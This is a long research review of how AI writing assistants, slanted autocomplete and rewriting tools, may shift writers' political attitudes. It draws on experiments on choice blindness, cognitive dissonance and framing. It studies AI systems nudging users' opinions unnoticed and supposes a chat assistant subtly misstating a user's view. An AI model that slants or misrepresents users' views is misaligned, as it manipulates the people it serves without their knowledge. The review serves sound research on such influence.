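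The suggestions were also much more slanted than ordinary autocomplete is known to be. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the full sentences that GPT-3 suggested supported the intended side. This fell to 62% when the model was finishing a sentence the participant had started, which is closer to what Smart Compose does. If ordinary autocomplete mostly follows the writer's own opinion, it might strengthen existing views more often than it changes them, which these experiments weren't designed to detect.

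The published experiments compare a strong slant with no assistant or with the opposite slant, so they do not show whether a weaker slant has a proportionally weaker effect. A tool that favours one side in 55% of its suggestions might move attitudes a little, or too little to matter in practice. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to assistants with different degrees of slant.

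GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old models. Newer ones can presumably write more convincing suggestions when instructed to take a side. They may also be better at working out what the user wants to say, so without such instructions they would be less likely to lead her to say something else. The old results are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect today, but they show that it didn't require a very capable model.

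Finally, both teams measured attitudes shortly after a single writing task. As Dolan points out, it remains unclear whether the shift lasts for weeks or months, or whether repeated exposure adds to it. A half-point shift that disappears within hours would matter little if it happened once, but people use autocomplete every day, so even a temporary effect could matter if using it again renews the shift.

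### Rephrasing messages about gun control

A different experiment found that AI could edit people's political messages without changing their policy positions. In October 2022, Argyle, Bail and colleagues put 1,574 Americans into online chats with someone who disagreed with them about gun laws (*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, 2023). In some of the chats, one of the two people had an assistant based on GPT-3. It intercepted that person's first message of more than four words, then a message on every other turn, and offered three alternatives each time. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one only made the message more polite. The person could send any of the alternatives, edit them or keep the original message.

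People accepted about two-thirds of the suggested rephrasings. Their partners rated the quality of the conversations about 4 percentage points higher, which mostly meant feeling understood and respected. But the assistant had no detectable effect on either person's views about gun regulation. Those views moved slightly during the conversations, about as much as in chats without the assistant.

Unlike in the autocomplete experiments, Argyle and colleagues wanted to change the tone of messages but not the positions they took. People on both sides got the same kind of help, and the assistant was not set up to promote a view on guns. The researchers checked that the rephrased messages covered the same topics as the originals, although this doesn't quite establish that they took the same position. Still, it would be odd if politeness systematically favoured one side of the gun debate.

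The experiment could also have missed a small effect. Only one person in each assisted pair used the tool, and only 44% of participants were in chats that reached the intended four interventions. Many people also have firm views about guns. The result is good evidence that this assistant didn't change policy positions much, but it can't exclude a shift of a few hundredths of a standard deviation.

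People who used the assistant did become more willing to respect political opponents and let them argue their case, by nearly as much as their partners did. The rephrased messages expressed this kind of respect, so the writers' attitudes moved in the same direction as their text, as they did with slanted autocomplete. However, the writers' partners also felt better treated and may have replied more kindly, so the experiment can't separate the effect of sending a respectful message from the effect of receiving one.

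Argyle and colleagues contacted participants again nearly three months later and found no sign that the effects had lasted. Few studies of AI writing tools follow up after so long, and this result is a reason to doubt that a single session with any assistant changes people permanently.

In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025) used a language model to vary the tone of political arguments, how well they were supported with reasons, and how much willingness to compromise they expressed. People who responded to better arguments wrote better replies and became more open to other viewpoints, but their political attitudes didn't change. Because they were replying to somebody else's text, the study provides little evidence about what happens to writers when AI changes their own.

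### Ordinary rewriting and the writer's own attitude

No published experiment seems to have measured writers' views on an issue before and after an ordinary AI assistant polished their finished text, so it is unknown how this, the most common case, affects their attitudes. The experiment on gun control comes closest, but it used a specially designed tool on short messages in the middle of a live argument.

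Two studies of AI rewriting could have measured its effect on writers' own views with one more question. Abdulhai and colleagues didn't ask for participants' views on money and happiness in their questionnaires. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance*, report writers' agreement with each proposition only from before they saw the AI's text. Asking again afterwards would have shown whether approving the AI's version changed the writers' views. In a later study of persuasion, the same team asked nearly 8,000 readers for their views both before and after reading a paragraph.

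The autocomplete results can't fill this gap, because autocomplete and rewriting tools are used at different stages of writing. People interviewed by Bhat and colleagues described getting suggestions while they were still working out what to say. Someone who asks for a rewrite has already decided what to say and can compare the new text with her own, which might make her harder to influence. But the rewrite usually keeps her position and states it more forcefully, so she has less reason to resist it than to resist a suggestion that contradicts her.

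If rewriting affects attitudes, it may therefore push people further in the direction they already lean. Comparing only group averages would miss this, because supporters and opponents would move in opposite directions. Researchers would have to measure how far each person moved towards their own side.

Experiments on rewriting would probably need large samples. In the 2023 experiment, a shift of about 0.5 in the text came with a shift of about 0.2 in attitudes. If the same ratio held for rewriting, which nobody knows, a rewrite that moved the text by 0.1 would move attitudes by 0.04. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, a simple comparison would need about 10,000 people in each group, compared with about 400 for an effect of 0.2. Measuring everyone's attitude beforehand would reduce these numbers, but we would still learn almost nothing from an experiment with 100 people that found no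 effect.

Mor Naaman, who worked on both autocomplete studies, told Science News that he uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he at least knows the initial idea is his. This keeps AI suggestions from influencing him before he has made up his mind, but nobody has tested whether it also keeps his opinion from changing when AI rewrites his text.

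## Experiments in which people were handed altered versions of their own answers

Naaman's habit of writing down his own thoughts first only helps if he sticks to them when he sees a different version. Psychologists have tested how well people do this, mostly without AI. They ask people for their views, secretly change some of the answers, and present the changed answers as the people's own. Many people don't object, and some defend a view they never expressed. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

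In the first such experiment, in 2005, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had picked it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) recount in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* that people reported only 13% of the swaps at the time. Few people care much which of two strangers is more attractive, so later experiments on moral and political views are more relevant here.

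### Reversed answers about morality and an election

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general moral principles. The others rated statements about current issues, such as whether governments should be forbidden to monitor email and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism.

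The questionnaire had two pages on a clipboard. On the first page, a lightly glued slip of paper showed some of the statements and covered reversed versions of them. When a participant folded this page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and stayed there. When she turned back to the first page, her own ratings were next to the reversed statements. If she had agreed that surveillance should be forbidden, she now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted.

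The experimenter asked each participant to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which now had the opposite meaning. He also restated each position ("so you do agree that...") to make sure they understood what the rating implied. Participants corrected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, including cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. In all, 69% accepted at least one reversal. Even when participants had answered strongly, with a 1 or a 9, they left almost a third of the reversals uncorrected.

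Three raters read transcripts of participants' explanations without knowing which answers the researchers had reversed. They agreed that 53% of participants had argued at least once for the opposite of their original position.

*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) used a similar trick during Sweden's 2010 election campaign. Participants marked how they meant to vote on a 100 mm line between the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, then rated 12 issues on which the coalitions disagreed, such as petrol taxes. Meanwhile, the experimenter secretly filled in a second set of answers favouring the other coalition and stuck it over the original. The experimenter did this to 113 people, altering an average of 6.8 answers each, and left the answers of 47 others unchanged. Everyone then explained some of the answers, watched the experimenter add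 up which coalition the answers favoured, and marked their voting intention again.

Participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 92% accepted a total that put them in the opposite camp. Their voting intentions moved an average of 15.9 mm towards the false total, compared with 1.7 mm towards the true total in the control group.

The study is best known for its estimate that 48% of participants were willing to consider switching coalitions. That includes 12% who were undecided before and after. Only 10% switched coalitions, though another 19% went from a definite preference to undecided. These are still large changes for one short conversation. But participants marked their intention moments after seeing the false total, and the researchers then revealed the trick, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would have voted differently.

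### Attitudes a week later

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) waited a week before revealing the trick, to find out whether the change in people's attitudes lasts. In the two experiments reported in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, 140 and 232 people rated political statements from 0 to 100 on a tablet and then went over four of their answers with an experimenter. The software had moved two of the four to the other side of the scale. Half the participants only read out each answer and said what position it implied, and the other half also gave their reasons. All of them could change an answer by pressing a button. Participants rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later and after about a week.

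Participants accepted about half of the altered answers. When they had only read the answer aloud, their attitude moved about 20 points towards the altered answer within minutes and was still about 10 points from the original a week later. When they had also given reasons, it moved about 30 points and was still about 20 points from the original after a week. By then, attitudes had moved to the opposite side of the scale for 41% of the accepted answers in the first experiment and 47% in the second, compared with 12% and 17% for answers that nobody had altered.

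These shifts are larger than the trick's average effect because they leave out the altered answers that people corrected. People had been less confident about the altered answers they accepted, so those attitudes may have been easier to move. A fairer test compares all altered answers with all unaltered ones, since the software chose at random which to alter. In that comparison, the trick moved attitudes by 12 or 13 points within minutes and by about 5 to 7 points after a week. The later shift is still notable for a single false answer, since participants had spent the week with their usual friends and news.

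The result about giving reasons also partly loses the benefit of random assignment. People who had to give reasons corrected about 10 percentage points more of the altered answers, so the ones they still accepted may have been the ones they cared about least. Across all altered answers, giving reasons added only about 3 points to the shift, which could be chance. Strandberg and colleagues found that initial confidence didn't predict how far attitudes moved, which counts somewhat against the idea that people had accepted the answers they cared about least. Perhaps having to explain an altered answer helps some people spot the error and makes others more attached to the answer.

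An altered answer may still influence people who correct it. In the second experiment, people who took longer over an altered answer before correcting it ended up slightly closer to it. Strandberg and colleagues suspect that these people had begun to argue for the false position before they noticed the change. These people may also have been less sure from the start.

The researchers think people work out what they believe partly from what they seem to have said, an idea known as self-perception theory. But the effect doesn't last for every kind of preference. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) found a change in preferences for faces, which Strandberg and colleagues report was gone after a week.

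### Who corrects the answers, and where the effect failed

People are more likely to correct an altered answer if they held a strong view. *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Strandberg, Hall and colleagues, 2019) tested eight possible predictors with 118 people, and only the extremity of the original answer clearly mattered. Interest in politics and enjoyment of difficult thinking made no detectable difference.

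The evidence that people spot larger alterations more easily is weak. The 2019 study found a small and uncertain effect, and the Swedish election study found none.

The results on knowledge are mixed. In the 2018 study, people who did better on a short reasoning test corrected more answers, but people who were more involved in politics didn't. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, financially sophisticated participants noticed more of the swaps. Knowing a lot about the particular question may help more than following politics in general.

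Choice blindness itself has replicated well. The Swedish group also found it during elections in Mexico, Chile and Colombia, according to the project report *How to change the opinion on opinion change*. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) describes how independent researchers repeated the election experiment in Argentina. Their 56 face-to-face participants missed 60% of the alterations, and a much larger online group missed 55%.

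The change in voting intention did not replicate. None of the 56 Argentinians changed their intended vote. Online, 5% of the people with altered answers changed theirs, compared with 3.9% of the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the 56 said they felt too strongly to vote for the other party, and others said the questions had not covered what mattered to them. People can apparently accept several false answers about policies and still keep their political loyalty.

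Grassi and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that many people notice the swap but don't mention it. They had 64 people choose between pictures on a computer and swapped the chosen picture on 8 of 30 trials. When participants were later told about the trick and asked to pick out the swapped trials, they identified 66% of the swaps they hadn't reported at the time. Their pupils had also widened at unreported swaps, a sign of surprise. Some had thought they pressed the wrong key, and others had assumed the swaps were part of the experiment.

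This probably explains some of the apparent blindness in the political experiments too, since it can be awkward to tell an experimenter that your own form is wrong. But Grassi and colleagues accept that their results may not fully apply to experiments with magic tricks, where people have less reason to suspect a computer error. Politeness also wouldn't explain why attitudes were different a week later, so some people must have changed their minds when they saw the altered answer, whether or not they noticed it was false.

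### The same trick with AI responses

AI companies train chat assistants partly on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people doing this work would notice if someone swapped their choices. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and explained half of their choices. Four times per worker, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected and labelled it as their choice. The workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%.

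The explanations suggest that people were less thoroughly fooled than this figure implies. Only 21% clearly described the substituted response. 34.5% described the person's original choice, and most of the rest were too vague to classify. Some people may have barely read the page and answered from memory.

The workers also had no particular stake in the questions the texts were about, and the page didn't let them compare the two responses. Wu didn't test whether their preferences changed afterwards. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can overlook a substituted text, but it doesn't show whether an AI rewrite changes what they believe.

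### How an AI rewrite differs from an altered answer

The comparison below uses the political experiments and an ordinary request to polish a post.

| | Altered survey answer | AI rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The person doesn't know that anyone has changed it | She asked for the change, but may miss parts of it |
| Stance | Moves to the opposite side | Usually stays on the same side but may become stronger or weaker |
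| Original | Hidden or overwritten | Usually still available |
| Chance to edit | Yes, if she notices an error | Yes, before she posts it |
| Reasons | She makes up her own, if the experimenter asks | The AI often adds or rewords them |
| Frequency | One session | Possibly every day |

An AI rewrite should have a smaller effect than the altered answers did, because it is not done in secret. If a sentence seems too strong, the writer can attribute it to the software, whereas participants in the experiments had every reason to think the answer was theirs. But this only helps if the writer notices the change. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (2024) compares overlooking such changes to a well-known experiment in which people watching a ball game failed to notice a man in a gorilla suit. A writer who is checking her grammar could just as easily miss that the software has removed a "perhaps".

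A smaller change in stance is probably easier to accept, but it also limits how far the writer's attitude can move. In the 2018 experiments, people who accepted a false answer ended up roughly halfway between it and their original one a few minutes later. If the same held for rewriting, a post that sounded 5 points more hostile to landlords would move its author's attitude by 2 or 3 points, and part of that would fade within a week. But the experiments pushed people towards the other side, and people may more readily adopt a stronger version of their own view. *Depolarizing American voters*, a study of false survey feedback in the United States, proposes testing whether more moderate and more extreme false answers have different effects.

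Many writers make little use of their ability to compare and edit, though it should also protect them. Participants in the 2018 experiments could correct an answer with one press of a button but left half of the false ones in place, and the writers studied by Röttger and colleagues mostly left the AI's paragraphs unedited.

When the AI supplies the reasons, the writer may become less attached to the new position than someone who had to invent reasons and defend it aloud. But if a neighbour asks, once the post is online, why she is so sure that landlords are to blame, she may start defending a certainty that the AI added, much as the Swedish participants defended their false answers. Repeated use could also increase the effect.

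Chat assistants can resemble these experiments more closely than rewriting tools do. Late in a long conversation, an assistant may begin a reply with "As you said" and then slightly misstate the user's view. The user hasn't asked for a rewording, and their original words are several screens up.

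## Why writing down a view can change it

People in the choice blindness experiments had to do something with the false answer, even if they only read it aloud. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied a more open version of this, asking people to argue for a view they don't hold. Those people often agree with the view a little more afterwards. Some explanations of this shift imply that an AI tool can change a writer's view only by influencing her while she is still working out what to say. Competing explanations imply that changing her finished text could be enough.

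### Discomfort or self-observation

Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, had Stanford students spend an hour on two deliberately dull tasks, refilling a tray with spools and giving 48 pegs repeated quarter turns. The experimenter then told some of them that his assistant hadn't turned up, and offered them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun. Afterwards an interviewer, apparently from a separate study, asked everyone to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. The $1 group averaged +1.35 and the $20 group −0.05. Students who hadn't been asked to tell anyone the tasks were fun averaged −0.45.

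Festinger's explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two thoughts that don't fit together, such as "that was boring" and "I told her it was fun". A student can reduce it by deciding that the tasks were quite enjoyable after all. But he has less need to if he has a good excuse for the lie, and $20 was a good excuse in 1959. Festinger and Carlsmith treat the total dissonance as depending on

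$$\frac{D}{D + C}$$

where *D* is everything that clashes with the statement and *C* is everything that justifies making it. If *D* is 2, raising *C* from 1 to 8 lowers the ratio from 0.67 to 0.20. Dissonance theory therefore predicts that people change their minds less when they are paid more, which is the opposite of what one might expect.

The experiment was small, with 20 students per group in the analysis. Festinger and Carlsmith left out 11 others, seven from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. Five had become suspicious, three had refused the job, two had told the woman the truth, and one had asked for her phone number so that he could explain later. Those students were probably among the least likely to persuade themselves that they had enjoyed the peg task, so leaving them out may have exaggerated the effect.

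In the 1960s Daryl Bem proposed self-perception theory, which explains the change in attitude without the discomfort. On this account, a student who hears himself praise the pegs for $1 concludes, as an onlooker would, that he must have liked them, whereas a student paid $20 can attribute his praise to the money. Bem's evidence was that observers who knew what participants had done, but not what they had thought or felt, could infer their attitudes.

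Dissonance and self-perception make the same prediction about the money, so separating them takes a different experiment. In 1974, Zanna and Cooper gave people a pill with no active ingredient and told some of them that it would make them tense. The encyclopedia article *Self perception theory* reports that these people didn't change their attitudes even when they had a free choice about the task. Presumably they blamed the pill for their discomfort, so they didn't need to relieve it by changing their attitudes. That favours dissonance, because an onlooker's inference wouldn't depend on a pill. But the experiment had only about ten people in each group.

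### Thinking up arguments

In the 1950s, Irving Janis and Bert King had already proposed a simpler explanation, that people who argue for a position convince themselves by thinking up new arguments. In their experiments, people who improvised a speech for a position they disagreed with moved towards it more than people who listened to a speech or read out a prepared one. Later versions of this idea are called biased scanning. Someone with a case to make searches her memory for points that support it and neglects the rest, so the case looks stronger to her than it is.

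Biased scanning predicts that a person's attitude depends on how much she argues, regardless of her reward. Festinger and Carlsmith tested this by secretly recording the conversations. Raters who didn't know each student's pay found that the $1 group had argued no harder or more convincingly than the $20 group. This counts against biased scanning as an explanation for their result, although a two-minute recording doesn't capture what a student thought about afterwards.

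There is also evidence that looking for arguments can change people's minds before they write anything. In *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player* (Greenwald, 1969), 50 students said whether they preferred a general or a specialised university education. Each then learned that they would have to write in favour of one or the other, chosen arbitrarily. While they still expected to write, they judged whether ten statements on the subject were valid and then gave their opinion again. They never wrote the essays. Among students who had preferred a general education, those preparing to argue for a specialised one ended up 3.3 points closer to it on a 20-point scale than those preparing to defend their own view. Among students who had preferred a specialised education, the corresponding difference was 1.0 point.

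Students who expected to defend their own side mostly accepted the statements that supported it and rejected the others, while those who expected to argue against it accepted about equally many from each side. This suggests that views shifted because the assignment made the second group fairer to the other side, which is a milder process than biased scanning. That process doesn't require a finished text, so neither dissonance about what they had written nor inferences from it can explain the shift.

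### Believing what you told your audience

People also adjust what they say to suit their listeners. Tory Higgins and William Rholes found in 1978 that these adjustments can then mislead the speakers themselves, which psychologists call the saying-is-believing effect. *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll, 2005) describes the procedure. Participants read about a man whose behaviour could look good or bad, for example confident or conceited. They then described him to someone who supposedly liked or disliked him. Their descriptions leaned towards that person's opinion, and so did their memories of what they had read, even two weeks later. The effect disappeared when people expected to send a message but never produced one.

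In their own experiments, Echterhoff and colleagues found that participants' memories shifted when they heard that the audience had correctly identified the man from their description, but not when they heard that the audience had failed. Producing the message therefore wasn't enough either. Memories also shifted after messages to members of the participant's own group but not to outsiders, and trust in the audience's judgement seemed to account for the difference. The other explanations don't obviously predict that feedback after the message would matter so much.

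These studies measured memory of a stranger, which differs from an opinion about rent caps. Echterhoff and colleagues mention an experiment in which participants were explicitly told to slant their description of a person. Their memories of the person still followed the slant, but their impressions no longer did. Knowing why she wrote something may therefore protect a writer's judgement but not her memory of the facts.

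A writer may change her mind simply because she reads a good point she hadn't considered, as she might after reading it in a newspaper. If that is the whole explanation, her view should change by the same amount whether she writes the point herself, accepts it from an assistant or reads it in a list.

### A replication in 39 laboratories

Many later experiments on dissonance had people write essays instead of having the conversation about pegs, and varied how free they were to refuse instead of how much they were paid. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated this kind of experiment with 4,898 students in 19 countries. They modelled it on a 1983 experiment that had found a very large effect (*d* = 2.40) with ten people per group.

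In most of the laboratories, students read that their university was considering a large rise in tuition fees, which hardly any of them wanted. Two groups had up to five minutes to write arguments for the rise, supposedly for a committee. The experimenter reminded one of these groups that they were free to refuse and simply told the other to begin. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for the university to examine. Most students had given their opinion on fees in a survey at least a week earlier.

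| Average | Free to refuse, argued for the rise | Told to argue for the rise | Free to refuse, wrote about other policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the rise afterwards (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change since the earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

The two groups that argued for the rise ended up with almost the same opinion (*d* = −0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04), although the reminder had clearly made one of them feel freer. This contradicts the standard version of dissonance theory. It is also a problem for self-perception theory, because people ordered to write an essay can attribute it to the order, just as people paid $20 to lie can attribute the lie to the money.

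Writing arguments for the rise softened students' opposition to it. Those who had freely argued for it supported it more than those who had written about other policies (*d* = 0.26, 0.18 to 0.34), and they had moved further since the earlier survey (*d* = 0.31, 0.22 to 0.41). They still opposed it, averaging 2.60 out of 9. Part of the change had nothing to do with the arguments, because the third group also moved by 0.47, and students who start near the bottom of a scale can mostly only move up.

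Nobody gave the students arguments for higher fees, so the difference is quite good evidence that people can persuade themselves. Vaidis and colleagues consider this explanation but also leave open a version of dissonance theory in which arguing against your own view is uncomfortable whether or not you had a choice. Students who argued for the rise did feel more conflicted. However, those who felt most conflicted ended up less favourable to it, and adjusting for the discomfort didn't shrink the effect of the essay. The discomfort may have accompanied the change without causing it. But the fiercest opponents of higher fees presumably felt the most conflict and were the hardest to move, so these correlations can't establish whether discomfort contributed to the change.

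Critics objected that the students who were told to write still felt moderately free, so they may have experienced dissonance too. In their reply, *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) accept that this group felt freer than its counterparts in most earlier studies. But they found nine studies in which the corresponding group felt even freer, and researchers had counted all nine as support for dissonance. Of the about 100 earlier studies of this kind that they list, only three had more than 50 people per group, and smaller studies can easily produce large effects by chance. They don't claim to have refuted dissonance theory, which other kinds of experiment also support.

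### How suggestions displace a writer's own ideas

Students writing about tuition fees had to find their own arguments. An AI assistant suggests arguments as soon as the writer pauses. Bhat and colleagues think this leads to what they call reactive writing, in which the writer keeps deciding whether they agree with the suggestions instead of working out what they think.

Some of the evidence comes from interviews in which 19 people watched replays of their own writing sessions. Several said that a suggestion from the assistant had made them lose a thought. One, a trained writer, began typing fast to keep the assistant from interrupting. Others found it easier to agree with a suggestion than to write something themselves. Two said that after a few good suggestions they had started pressing Tab before reading to the end.

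After accepting a suggestion, people often added their own experience to it. One person read a suggestion about raising awareness of issues and began thinking of how they did this at work. Another said that the assistant had made the disadvantages of social media seem greater, "and I started thinking less about the pros". This resembles biased scanning, except that the assistant chose the direction of the search.

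Interviews like these depend on people knowing why they did something, and the choice blindness experiments give reason to doubt that they do. The logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment are a useful check on the interviews. The writer had an assistant in 829 sessions and worked alone in the other 462. Bhat and colleagues used a language model to sort the suggestions and the posts into 20 topics, such as addiction, bullying and connection with friends.

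Writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 3.97 times the odds of covering that topic in their post (95% confidence interval 3.65 to 4.23). For example, if 20% of people who saw no suggestion about loneliness wrote about it, about 50% of those who saw one would. Part of this difference is automatic, because anyone who accepts a suggested sentence about loneliness has then covered loneliness. When only the words people typed themselves are counted, the odds ratio is the 1.65 mentioned earlier, or 29% in the same example. Each additional suggestion on a topic was associated with 4.4 more words about it in the post, and the writer had typed about two of them.

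The pattern was the same for the assistant with a critical slant. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of its suggestions and 14.5% of the text in the posts. Writers had typed about half of the text in the posts themselves. As a group, assisted writers also covered a narrower range of topics than people writing alone.

The time people spent also suggests that they did more than copy the model's suggestions. On average, assisted writers took 31% of their text from the model but finished only about 7.5% sooner, presumably because weighing the suggestions took up much of the time they saved on typing.

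As with the 1.65 figure, these links may partly reflect the assistant following what writers had already typed. But the interviews make it plausible that the assistant also influenced the writers.

### Which explanations fit the AI experiments

Few participants in the autocomplete experiments noticed the assistant's slant or thought it had affected them. This is hard to reconcile with dissonance as the reason their views changed. A sentence causes discomfort only if the writer notices that it conflicts with her view, and the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed mostly accepted sentences they agreed with, or at least didn't disagree with. A post can still end up very different from what its author meant to write, even if no single sentence bothers her.

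Self-perception fits the lack of awareness better. The interviewees felt in control because they could have rejected or edited anything, so they had good reason to treat the finished post as their own opinion. But if self-perception explains the effect, a warning about the assistant's bias should have weakened it by giving people another explanation for the post's content. In the experiment on four political topics, warnings made no measurable difference, which counts against self-perception, though not decisively.

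A list of the AI's arguments also changed people's views less than the assistant did, which suggests that new information alone doesn't explain the effect, though it may explain part of it. Somebody who had never connected social media with misinformation learned something from the assistant's suggestion, and may have paid more attention to it there than in a list.

Saying-is-believing has a different problem, which is that participants in every group wrote for the same imaginary readers. Tuning their posts to those readers can't explain why the groups ended up with different attitudes, unless writers took the suggestions as a sign of what a sensible audience thinks. One interviewee did say that the suggestions sounded like someone who had researched the subject. If writers do take the suggestions this way, those who trust the assistant more should shift more.

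In the 2023 experiment, posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence. If the assistant had persuaded people first and only then influenced their writing, the slant should have grown as they wrote. It seems more likely that the text changed first. This counts against slow persuasion but fits the other explanations, because a slanted opening could cause discomfort, serve as evidence of what the writer thinks, or lead her to look for examples that support it.

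Of these explanations, biased scanning fits the evidence best. It explains how people can be influenced without noticing, because they come up with the examples themselves, and why a list would have less effect. It also fits the finding that students who spent five minutes arguing for higher fees became less opposed to them, regardless of how free they felt. The strongest evidence that another process is also involved comes from the choice blindness experiments, where people who had only read out a false answer still moved towards it. They didn't need to search for arguments, although some may have done so silently.

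### What the explanations predict for a finished text

An assistant that completes sentences can affect all of these processes, because the writer is still looking for ideas and hasn't yet committed to a view. But suppose the woman who wrote "Landlords in this city charge too much" asks for a more forceful version, gets "Landlords in this city are bleeding tenants dry", and posts it. She had already decided what she thought before she asked, so the explanations differ on whether the new wording would change her view.

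If biased scanning is the main cause, the rewrite should barely change her view, because she searched for reasons before the AI was involved. The risk is that she becomes more hostile to landlords later, when a neighbour challenges the post and she has to think of reasons why "bleeding dry" is fair. A rewrite that adds reasons of its own is also more likely to affect her. The students who expected to defend their own side were quick to accept arguments for it, so she may accept a new argument against landlords without much thought and become more hostile to them that way.

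Dissonance theory also predicts little change, since the new sentence supports the view she already holds. She might feel uncomfortable if the AI had made her sound friendlier to landlords than she is and she had posted it anyway. But she could relieve that discomfort by editing or deleting the post, which would be easier than changing her mind.

Self-perception theory makes the more worrying prediction that her attitude will shift more as time passes. The post is public evidence of what she thinks, and it states a stronger view than her draft did. For now she remembers the draft, which is better evidence, but in a month she may remember only the post. An effect of new arguments, by contrast, would probably fade. Highlighting the words the AI added should reduce the shift, at least while she remembers which ones they were.

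She wrote the draft for her neighbours, but the AI adjusted it, so saying-is-believing applies only if approving the AI's version counts as producing the message. If it does, she should come to believe the stronger version when neighbours she trusts agree with it, but not when they are baffled by it.

Finally, if a rewrite changes views by giving people new information, "bleeding tenants dry" should not change her view at all, because it contains no facts she didn't already have. Her view should change only when the rewrite includes something she didn't know, and the change should be the same as if she had read it in a stranger's post.

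An experiment could distinguish between most of these predictions. Researchers would measure people's attitudes, ask them to write a short post, and randomly assign them to four groups. The first group would get their posts back with only the spelling corrected, the second with stronger wording but the same reasons, and the third with new reasons but equally cautious wording. The fourth would get the same spelling corrections as the first, but would also read the new reasons in somebody else's post. Everyone would answer the attitude questions again that day and a month later.

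If only the new reasons changed people's views, and did so equally no matter who seemed to have written them, information would be the likely cause. If the reasons changed views more when they appeared in a person's own post, something about authorship would matter too. If stronger wording alone changed views, that would suggest self-perception, especially if the change were larger after a month. Half of each group could also defend their post in a short reply before the first follow-up, to test whether arguing for a view causes most of the change.

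## How wording alone changes judgement

"Landlords charge too much" and "landlords are bleeding tenants dry" can describe the same rents. If people judge the landlords differently depending on which they read, psychologists call the difference a framing effect. They usually test for it by giving different descriptions to randomly chosen groups and comparing the answers.

In equivalence framing, the facts stay the same and only the description changes, as in "30% of tenants had a rent increase" and "70% of tenants had no rent increase." Emphasis framing changes which facts get the most attention. One article about a rent cap might focus on families who can't pay, and another on landlords who stop doing repairs. Ali and Hassan (2023), in *Semantic-based Unsupervised Framing Analysis (SUFA)*, define emphasis framing as repeatedly highlighting some information about an issue while omitting other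 relevant aspects.

It is reasonable to change your mind because of emphasis framing, since somebody who reads about the repairs may have learned something. It is harder to defend having one opinion of a rent cap when you hear "30%" and another when you hear "70%".

An AI edit can introduce either kind of framing. It would be equivalence framing if an assistant changed "three in ten of my neighbours got a rent increase" to "seven in ten of my neighbours kept the same rent". The rewrite that turned a complaint about landlords into "Rising rents are putting real pressure on households" is emphasis framing, because it leaves out the landlords and mentions households instead. Swapping a single term often falls between the two. "Property owner" is close to a synonym for "landlord", but it also covers people who live in their own homes and have no tenants.

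### The disease problem

The best-known test of equivalence framing is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme, whose outcome was certain.

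Another 155 students read descriptions of the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose the first programme this time. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

Their explanation is that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some starting point, and that each additional life matters a little less than the one before. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the value of saving *x* people is √*x* and the value of losing *x* people is −√*x*. When the programmes are described as saving lives, the certain one looks better:

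$$\sqrt{200} \approx 14.1 \quad \text{compared with} \quad \tfrac{1}{3}\sqrt{600} \approx 8.2$$

When they are described in terms of deaths, the gamble does:

$$-\sqrt{400} = -20 \quad \text{compared with} \quad -\tfrac{2}{3}\sqrt{600} \approx -16.3$$

The description changes the starting point from "everyone dies" to "nobody dies", and that is enough to reverse the choice. (The full theory also allows for people treating a probability of two-thirds as if it were somewhat lower, which pushes in the same direction.)

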